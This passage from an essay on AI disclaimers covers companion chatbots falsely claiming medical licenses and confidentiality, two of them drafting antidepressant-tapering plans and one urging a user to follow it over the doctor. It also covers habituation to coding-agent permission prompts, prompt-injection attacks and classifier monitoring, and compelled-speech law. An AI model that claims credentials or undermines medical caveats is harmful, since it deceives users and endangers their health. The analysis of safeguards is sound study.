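The defense is weakest for claims about the service itself. Hengesbach and Winters tested five Character.AI therapists and psychiatrists for *No license required* (2026), and all five promised confidentiality when asked. But the company's fine print allows it to share user data with third parties. A user who believes the promise enters real secrets into the company's database. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general called for protections for such conversations in any sale of the bankrupt company's assets (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections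 in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Pennsylvania also relies on its Medical Practice Act, under which the notice may matter little. In a deception case, the notice would be part of the net impression. The Act instead bars people from practicing or offering to practice medicine without a license, and a court can order them to stop without proof that anyone was harmed. If the court accepts the state's theory, disclaimers may not be enough for a product that lets its characters claim credentials, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026).

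Several legislatures have also regulated the claim rather than the notice. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a California law that bars chatbots from implying that they hold a health care license. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" may be too strong a word for some of these laws, since Tennessee's, as Wiley Connect describes it, prohibits companies from advertising or presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional.

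The problem extends beyond one company, but not to every chatbot. In June 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other role-playing and companion sites had given White false Pennsylvania license numbers, including "12345". Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. So whether a conversation undermines the notice above or below it depends on how the company trains and instructs the model, which a rule about the notice's position doesn't govern.

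### Agreement and tone

A chatbot can also weaken a caveat without denying it. In the test by Hengesbach and Winters, the user wanted to come off antidepressants, much like the man with the companion subscription who asks about his in June. At first the chatbots discouraged harmful steps such as stopping abruptly. Later, two of the five supported a gradual reduction supervised by the chatbot and wrote personalized plans, and one of them encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. Another reply in the test was "I'm supposed to tell you to trust the professionals." That reply includes the usual caveat but presents it as a formality that the user can ignore.

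Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens. The two organizations behind the test also want stricter laws, and Winters had signed the 2025 complaint. But the caution came before the agreement, so someone who had checked those two chatbots only at the outset would have thought them reasonably safe. A permanent notice might not have helped much either, since the banners about flattery in the larger experiment had no clear effect on the chatbot's influence.

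A chatbot's tone can also weaken a caveat at the foot of the screen. People relied on nearly every answer that began "I am certain it's". Reinecke argues in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that people instinctively treat language as a sign of a mind and trust humanlike systems more, and questions whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a sufficient warning against this. Luria (2025) writes in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that most people already know they aren't talking to a human but feel a connection anyway. Luria would rather have companies remove phrases like "I also feel that way sometimes" than add another notice that the chatbot isn't human.

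Advertisements use tone too, but an advertiser sets it once, and a regulator can judge the finished ad. A chatbot adapts its tone to each user, so the same notice may appear below a neutral answer for one person and below months of affectionate messages for another.

### Asking a chatbot about its own limits

Unlike someone reading a billboard, a chatbot user who has doubts can ask the chatbot what it does badly. If the answers were accurate, they could make up for a notice the user had missed.

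Kindroid, one of the companies whose chatbots gave White a false license number, explained that a model playing a physician "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role" and cannot consult the medical board's registry. The false promises of confidentiality probably have the same cause. A model can't check who has access to the company's servers, so it is likely to answer as a therapist would unless the company supplies the facts in the model's instructions or training.

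A chatbot's account of its limits can also change within minutes. When White asked a Replika character whether it was a doctor, it said it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. After being told it was a doctor, it gave a license number. In the *Walters* case, ChatGPT similarly contradicted itself about a link it had said it could not open.

A chatbot can always correctly say that it has no medical license, but it is much harder for a model to state how likely it is to be wrong about a particular drug. The doubt that older models expressed predicted their errors poorly, and even a very good model can't report its error rate on antidepressants unless someone has measured that rate and given it to the model.

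Companies could easily test whether a chatbot gives correct answers about ordinary facts of the product. Microsoft could ask Copilot 100 times how long a document it can summarize and compare the replies with the 80,000-word limit on its support pages. A company that did this for all its main limits would learn whether users can rely on what the chatbot says about them. It would also have to repeat the test in long conversations and under role-play, where the therapists' answers went wrong.

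### When the caveat reaches somebody else

The premise that the reader is also the decision-maker fails whenever one person gets the caveat and another acts on the answer.

With voice products, the person using the assistant may never see a written notice. A parent might set up a smart speaker through a phone app, tap past a notice there, and put the speaker in a kitchen where everyone asks it questions. Character.AI can also play its characters' messages aloud in lifelike voices, as Hengesbach and Winters point out, and someone who listens may never look at the notice at the foot of the chat. The FTC's 2023 definition solves part of this problem by requiring a spoken disclosure for a spoken claim. But if the notice plays only at the start, a teenager who walks into the kitchen afterwards won't hear it.

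When a product is built on another company's model, there is an extra company between the model's developer and the user. A developer may describe a model's weaknesses in a system card and print a fixed notice under the chat box in its own app. If a clinic builds a chatbot on the same model through the programming interface, the notice isn't included. Patients see whatever caveats the clinic chooses to show, and its staff may not have read the system card. Customers of NOVA AI, the service that Italy investigated, may not have known whose chatbot was answering them.

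Character.AI involves another party, the user who creates the character. Its terms and guidelines forbid creators from making chatbots that give medical advice. This rule is addressed to creators, but the people who use their chatbots need to know it too. Someone who opens a ready-made psychiatrist has little reason to suspect that it breaks a rule.

State chatbot laws often put the duty to disclose on the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, according to Wiley Connect. This works well for identity notices, because a clinic knows that it is using AI, but less well for limitation statements. The clinic can warn patients that the chatbot handles drug interactions poorly only if the developer found the weakness and reported it, or if the clinic did its own testing. A rule about where the clinic puts its caveat doesn't require the developer to test the chatbot or report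 its weaknesses, or the clinic to run its own tests.

### Permission prompts and agents that nobody watches

Capability warnings for agents should be the easiest caveats to place well. A coding agent's permission prompt appears when the user is deciding whether to allow an action, and it easily meets the FTC's 2023 requirement that a disclosure be unavoidable.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stop reading its permission prompts, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. They approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that they aren't reading, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands.

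The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

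This is much better evidence of habituation than the short experiments on chatbot notices could provide. It also counts against the conclusion of the argument from advertising. The warning was in an ideal place, and the person who saw it decided whether to run the command, yet most people approved it. People may reject dangerous commands more often on real projects, because the testers had no work of their own to lose and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts. But they would have to reject them nearly four times as often for the prompts to stop even half.

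The replacement, auto mode, sends each action to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Unlike newspaper readers, who can't remove the fine print from future advertisements, many users had already switched off some of the warnings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

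Users respond differently to plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they find more hazards in them, because some rejections must be about style or scope rather than danger. A plan is also the closest thing a coding agent has to an upfront disclosure, because it comes before the work and users can compare it with what they asked for.

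Some risks are hard to show a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, such as an order to send private data to a stranger. The user may never open the page. A general warning that web pages can contain such instructions is true, but it doesn't help the user identify the dangerous page. Anthropic scans incoming material and, if something looks like an attack, adds a specific and timely warning to the text that the model works from, so the warning goes first to the model.

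Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 of these attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar setting called Auto-review. No successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but there were only 72 different attacks. If repeating an attack always gave the same outcome, the success rate on new attacks could still be as high as about 4%.

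The announcement itself is ordinary marketing, written in advance, and advertising rules fit it well. The company claims just below the headline that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than manual review in its testing. Its advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems comes near the end of an article listed as a 16-minute read. A footnote mentions that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the comparison. Under the FTC's guidance on proximity, that disclosure belongs beside the 5.83% figure.

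Once an AI agent is running, the user may not be reading its output. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. A warning in one window could scroll past while he is looking at another. In a long session inside the company, auto mode flagged commands that would have shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips. A larger caveat in that window would have helped only if someone had been reading it.

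The person who weighed the risk may not be the person who uses the agent, either. Administrators can set the mode for an entire organization, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A new employee can therefore start work in auto mode without seeing the advice about production systems, even if an administrator read it carefully.

### Salespeople, influencers and a caveat that can answer back

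Advertising law has never required all three premises to hold. Consumer law covers car salespeople, who improvise and can persuade a customer to disregard a warning in the printed contract. It also covers influencers, who write the posts that companies pay for.

| | Does the seller write the message in advance? | Can later messages undo the disclosure? | Does the person who sees the disclosure decide? |
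|---|---|---|---|
| Web page for a cooler | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Influencer's post | No, the influencer does | Rarely | Usually |
| Car salesperson | No | Yes | Usually |
| Companion chatbot | No | Yes | Usually |
| Unwatched agent | No | Yes | Often not |

Influencers are a weak precedent for chatbots because an influencer finishes the post before followers read it, so anyone can check whether the payment disclosure is visible without clicking "more". A salesperson is a much closer match, but the law can't rely on position there because there is no page on which to put the disclosure. Instead, it has to hold the company responsible for what its representative tells customers, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. These examples show that consumer law can cover a seller who improvises, but they give little support to placement rules in particular.

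Chatbots are easier to supervise than salespeople in one respect. A company can put the same question to a model thousands of times before release and correct the model for all users at once, while a dealership can't rehearse every conversation its staff will have. Three leading chatbots refused to claim medical licenses, which suggests that companies can control at least that answer.

Unlike a printed advertisement, a chatbot can use a person's reply to judge whether he has taken a caveat into account, and explain it again if he hasn't. Suppose the man with the companion subscription asks in June whether he can stop his antidepressants. The chatbot could explain that it doesn't know his medical history and that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, then ask whether he can reach the doctor who prescribed them. If he answers that he will just halve the dose tonight, he hasn't taken the caveat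 into account, and the chatbot can put it in other words.

Some evidence supports caveats inside the conversation. The hedges that improved accuracy on medical questions and the disclaimer that improved reliance on logic questions were both worded as the chatbot's own statements. But neither experiment included a chatbot that checked whether people had understood. If such checks appeared after every answer, users could start treating them like permission prompts. The high rejection rate for plans suggests it is better to ask rarely, in ordinary language, before a decision that matters.

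This kind of caveat is harder for a regulator to inspect. An official can measure the type on a banner, but finding out whether a chatbot explains its limits and sticks to them would take many long conversations. The official would have to repeat the conversations when the company changes the model. A short test would probably have missed the two plans for coming off antidepressants, which appeared only after the chatbots had given more cautious advice.

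## Rules that go beyond placement, and the limits on compelling a warning

If a well-placed caveat doesn't change most people's decisions, lawmakers could stop requiring it or require something stronger. Legal scholars disagreed about that choice long before chatbots needed caveats. The U.S. Constitution also limits what lawmakers can make a company say and how large they can make it print the words.

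### Whether required disclosure can work at all

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) argue that laws requiring companies to disclose information fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics of passing such laws, the companies' incentives and, most of all, people's limited ability to use the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

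Much of this applies to AI notices. Legislatures have required them without testing them, and they may protect a company in court even if few users read them.

"Cannot be fixed" is too strong, though. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the two professors ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. In the weight-loss study that the FTC relied on, for example, stating the average customer's result removed nearly all of the misunderstanding. But that study measured what people thought an advertisement meant, so it doesn't show that they made better purchases.

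Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, replies differently, arguing that the experience of using a product can also inform people, although critics assume that a notice has to consist of words or symbols. Calo calls this "visceral" notice. For example, a law might require phone cameras to make a shutter sound so that people know someone is taking their picture. A website that collects personal information could adopt a more formal style, because formality tends to put people on their guard.

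A voice assistant could similarly use an audibly synthetic voice, and an agent could make a distinctive sound before it spends money, so users would not need to read a screen. Sounds suit identity notices and capability warnings, because they can signal that a machine is talking or that a payment is about to happen. They suit limitation statements less well, because a sound cannot convey that a tax helper uses last year's rates. A signal also has to be rare to be informative. The shutter sounds only when someone takes a picture, whereas a voice that is always synthetic amounts to a general notice.

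### Requiring proof that users understand

Lauren Willis, a law professor, argues in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* that companies can "run circles around" disclosure and design rules because they run experiments and analyze data much faster than regulators can write new rules. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, a company can follow detailed requirements exactly and still deceive its customers.

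Willis would instead set a standard for the result, such as how many customers understand a product or use it suitably. The proposal is modeled on emissions standards, which limit what a car emits and leave the engine's design to the manufacturer. A company would then have a reason to use its experiments to inform people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses tests of this kind for drugs sold without a prescription. In a label comprehension study, consumers read the proposed label and answer questions about it, often about an imagined patient. In a self-selection study, consumers decide whether the drug is right for them, and researchers compare their decisions with their medical histories. The second test is harder to pass because someone can correctly answer that people with ulcers shouldn't take a drug and then choose it despite having an ulcer.

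A comprehension test for the AI tax helper, which handles only wage income, could work as follows:

1. **Sample.** The tester draws 400 recent users at random, including phone users and people who read poorly. They use the helper as they normally would and, unlike in Cyberspace.com's survey, nobody points out the caveat.
2. **Questions.** Some questions describe people the helper can't serve, such as Ana, who has a salary and $2,000 of freelance income. Others describe people it can serve, such as Ben, who has only a salary. Without Ben, a user who distrusted the helper for everything would get a perfect score.
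3. **Pass mark.** The company has to show, with a 95% confidence interval, that at least 80% of users answer each kind of question correctly. With 400 people, about 336 (84%) would have to be right. With 100 people the estimate is less precise, so about 88 would have to be right.
4. **Retest.** The company repeats the test after a significant change to the interface, the price or the model. The regulator also orders tests on dates the company doesn't know in advance, using the version that ordinary customers see.

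A company that failed could rewrite the caveat, move it, or make the helper handle freelance income so that no caveat was needed. Under a placement rule, the company would get no credit for improving the helper.

If each participant cost $20, a round would cost $8,000, which is trivial for a company with millions of users but a burden for a small developer that changes its product every week. Regulators would also have to choose the questions and the pass mark, and companies would argue for easy questions and a low mark.

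The easiest way to pass without informing anyone is to test what people already know. If the only question was whether AI can make mistakes, a company could remove its notice and still pass, because hardly anyone thinks AI is infallible. Removing the notice would be harmless if it taught nothing, but the company would then have a certificate of understanding that didn't cover freelance income. Companies could also coach users by showing them the answers during registration.

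A self-selection test would be harder to game. A user might answer correctly about Ana but still enter $300 of their own freelance income because it seems too little to matter. The tester would compare users' decisions with their tax records, which costs more and requires access to private documents.

### Making the condition operate

A company can also require customers to meet a condition of use before they continue. In December 2024, the FDA issued a final rule that lets a company sell certain drugs without a prescription if it adds a condition that ensures consumers choose or use them appropriately without a health care provider's supervision (FDA, 2024). The FDA's example is a questionnaire about whether the drug is right for the consumer. With a questionnaire, the company can refuse to sell a drug to people who report kidney disease, while a label can only warn them not to take it.

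The tax helper could ask, "Did you earn any money last year apart from wages?" and send customers to another service if they answer yes. They wouldn't need to notice or remember a caveat. Google similarly requires a parent to switch on Gemini for a child under 13.

A question at registration suits conditions of use and well-defined weaknesses. It can't replace the warning "AI can make mistakes", because it can't identify who will later receive a wrong answer. A general-purpose chatbot would have to ask again whenever the subject changed.

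Companies would turn away some people unnecessarily, such as a customer whose small freelance income wouldn't have affected the calculation. They would also have to collect more private information, which for a medical chatbot would include health details. And someone who answers yes and finds the helper closed can start again and lie by answering no.

The CHPA (2024), a trade group for makers of nonprescription drugs, supports using technology to help people choose drugs. But it objects that the FDA's provision on simultaneous marketing, which lets a prescription version stay on sale, weakens companies' incentive to use the new route. An AI company that voluntarily screened its users would have a similar problem, because the users it turned away could go to a competitor that didn't screen.

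A company could satisfy a badly written rule by asking "Is your tax return simple?" and preselecting "Yes". Most customers would click through and learn nothing, and the company would have a record of them confirming they qualified. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check whether the step screened out the customers who didn't qualify, as a self-selection study does.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

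Another option is to keep users from accepting the AI's advice right away. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose ways to make meals lower in carbohydrates with the help of a simulated AI. Depending on the design, people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, wait for its suggestion, or ask to see it.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so a forced pause may do less for those inclined to take the first answer they see.

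The evidence with language models is thinner. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, withholding the model's final answer had no clear benefit and slowed people down on one of the two tasks. Claude Code's permission prompts also interrupted people, yet testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands. This is probably because approving a command takes only a click, while making a choice first requires some thought about the problem.

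If a rule imposed a ten-second pause on every answer, someone who asks 20 questions a day would lose about 20 hours a year. If the pause applied only to the 13.5% of answers flagged in the earlier example, the loss would fall to less than three hours. Even then, the ratings in the 2021 experiment suggest that users may dislike the pause enough to switch products.

Companies could comply with a rule about the length of a pause or the presence of a text box without making anyone think. A user can spend a ten-second pause reading email, and a box that asks for the user's own view first might accept a single letter. Both would satisfy the rule but not a performance standard.

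### When the government can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for required statements:

| Test | When courts use it | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates the content of speech | It must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws are |
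| Intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech, such as advertising | It must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | For commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | It must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most such laws survive |

The third test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers who advertised that they worked for a contingency fee. Ohio required them to disclose that clients might still have to pay some fees and costs, and the Court upheld the requirement. The FTC's guide on "free" is similar, since in both situations the seller makes an attractive offer and the disclosure describes its terms. A law requiring the tax helper's company to state its monthly charge would therefore very likely be upheld.

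The U.S. Supreme Court made required notices harder to defend in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), decided five to four. A California law required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which try to discourage abortion, to tell patients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice wasn't about the centers' own services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

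Unlicensed centers had to state that they had no medical license. The majority held that this notice would probably fail even under *Zauderer*. California had given no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics, and its lawyers denied at the hearing that the law was meant to correct that mistake. The notice was also too burdensome, since a billboard that said only "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement from the government, in as many as 13 languages.

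The majority added that it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought this reassurance too vague to prevent lawsuits, because almost every disclosure law requires someone to deliver a particular message.

### A label that covered the joke

The size of a label was central to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case about AI-made media. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a campaign advertisement with an altered version of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed a law against deceptive election media. It exempted parody videos only if they carried a label throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text. Such a label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

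In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the law. The court held that a label this large "drowns out" the message, and that it would be too burdensome even under the more lenient standard for commercial speech. It left in place only the requirement that audio recordings carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between, which the judge found reasonable on its face.

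In August 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, permanently barred the state from enforcing any of the law, including the spoken notice, against the plaintiffs. The judge objected that the audio rule singled out candidates who portrayed themselves. California offered to drop the type-size requirement to save the parody label, but the court refused because, with the rest of the law gone, parodists would have had to label their work while people who set out to deceive would not. California has appealed, but the arguments described in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, concern a companion law on social media platforms.

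The case is an imperfect guide to AI products because political parody gets the strongest constitutional protection, while a notice beside a chatbot's answer may count as commercial speech. But a required commercial warning can also fail in court because of its size. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco*, the full Ninth Circuit found that a required warning on advertisements for sugary drinks was probably too burdensome. The warning would have taken up 20% of each advertisement, according to the 2025 *Kohls* decision.

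In most chatbots, a notice in the same type size as the answer would take up much less space. The notice "AI can make mistakes. Check important answers." is seven words, or about 2% of the text with a 300-word answer. But a notice as long as the one in *NIFLA* would make up about three-quarters of the text with a ten-word answer. A law that fixes the type size or wording can therefore be harmless on one screen and excessive on another, which is an argument for the FTC's more flexible requirement that a disclosure be difficult to miss.

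### Which AI caveats are factual and uncontroversial

No court has ruled on most AI caveats. The table sets out the main arguments a court would probably hear about seven of them.

| Caveat | For treating it as purely factual and uncontroversial | Against, or against requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| "Free for 30 days, then $12 a month" | It states the terms of the offer, as in *Zauderer* | Very little |
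| "You are talking to an AI" | It is true and easy to check | It could interrupt fiction that the user has chosen |
| "This chatbot is not a licensed therapist" | It is true, and some chatbots have claimed licenses | *NIFLA* rejected a similar notice for lack of evidence that people were confused |
| "AI can make mistakes" | It is true of current models, and companies already print it | Most people already know it |
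| "In our tests, 6 in 100 answers about drug interactions contained an error" | It reports a measurement | Someone has to decide what counts as an error |
| "Companion chatbots can harm teenagers' mental health" | It resembles accepted health warnings | Scientists and companies may dispute the size or cause of the harm |
| "This system puts fairness ahead of accuracy" | It describes a decision by the developer | It makes the company adopt the government's view of that decision |

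One dispute is over what "uncontroversial" means. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast several Ninth Circuit decisions on product warnings. In 2019 the court upheld a notice that carrying a cell phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. It later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. On this reasoning, requiring a warning that states an error rate is legally safer than requiring one that makes a prediction about teenagers' mental health.

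A Colorado law that required social media companies to warn young users about health risks shows how a court might treat the second kind. The state called the warnings factual and noncontroversial. According to KUNC's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025), the federal judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in informing young people about excessive use, but considered the warnings opinions on a matter of scientific and social debate and blocked the law. The industry group NetChoice has since challenged a similar Minnesota law, which a suicide prevention charity supports, MPR News (2026) reports. A federal court also blocked a Texas law on food warning labels after finding that the warnings were not uncontroversial, according to DLA Piper (2026).

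Hardly anyone disputes that "AI can make mistakes," so the notice is easy to defend as factual but harder to defend as necessary. Under *NIFLA*, the government has to show that a disclosure addresses a real problem. A company could argue that users already know, citing the survey by Kelley and colleagues, and that telling them again doesn't help, citing the experiments in which general notices changed little. A state would have a stronger case for a notice about licenses, because it could point to chatbots that gave investigators and reporters false license numbers. In *NIFLA*, California had no comparable evidence against the pregnancy centers.

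Courts also disagree about whether such a notice is commercial speech, and whether *Zauderer* applies if nobody has been misled. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* explains that the Colorado judge found the health warnings noncommercial partly because they weren't advertisements and proposed no transaction. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a notice in the middle of a conversation. NIFLA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Institute of Family and Life Advocates* (2026) would go further, limiting *Zauderer* to what a business must add to its own advertising. The state's best reply is that a limitation statement, like a medicine label, describes a product people use and often pay for.

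The first big test for AI is a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law for now. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models, and was inclined to see them as factual. But the judge doubted that *Zauderer* reached so far beyond misleading advertising, and applied intermediate scrutiny instead. xAI has appealed. Supporters of the law compare the summaries to ingredient labels, according to S.T.O.P. (2026), an anti-surveillance group.

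If courts adopt the narrower view, a caveat that corrects an advertisement will be much safer from legal challenge than one required of every chatbot. A state could still make Pieces explain its advertised error rate, but it might not be able to force a competitor to publish an error rate if it hasn't advertised one.

The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives raises the hardest wording problem. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argues in its comment that developers make editorial choices when they decide what a model should write, and that the Constitution protects many of those choices. It objects that the FTC's open-ended standard for adequate disclosure would give the agency wide discretion to police those choices. Like the digital-rights groups' objection to compelled speech, this objection is weaker if the company only has to disclose a fact in its own words. The ACLU distinguishes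 AI that produces expression from AI that makes decisions about hiring or housing, which it thinks the government may regulate as conduct.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts rather than judgments, to tie those facts to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They also note that courts seem more suspicious of disclosures that undercut a company's own message. This is a problem for limitation statements, because customers most need a caveat when the advertising has promised too much.

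The stronger rules also carry constitutional risks. A comprehension standard would avoid the government script that troubled the Court in *NIFLA*, because each company could choose its wording. But a company might have to repeat a message many times to reach 80% comprehension, and a court could find that burden excessive. A questionnaire that blocks access to a chatbot may be harder to defend than a notice, because it keeps people from receiving speech rather than adding to it. Requiring the questionnaire before an agent transfers money is easier to defend, because the law would then be regulating a payment.
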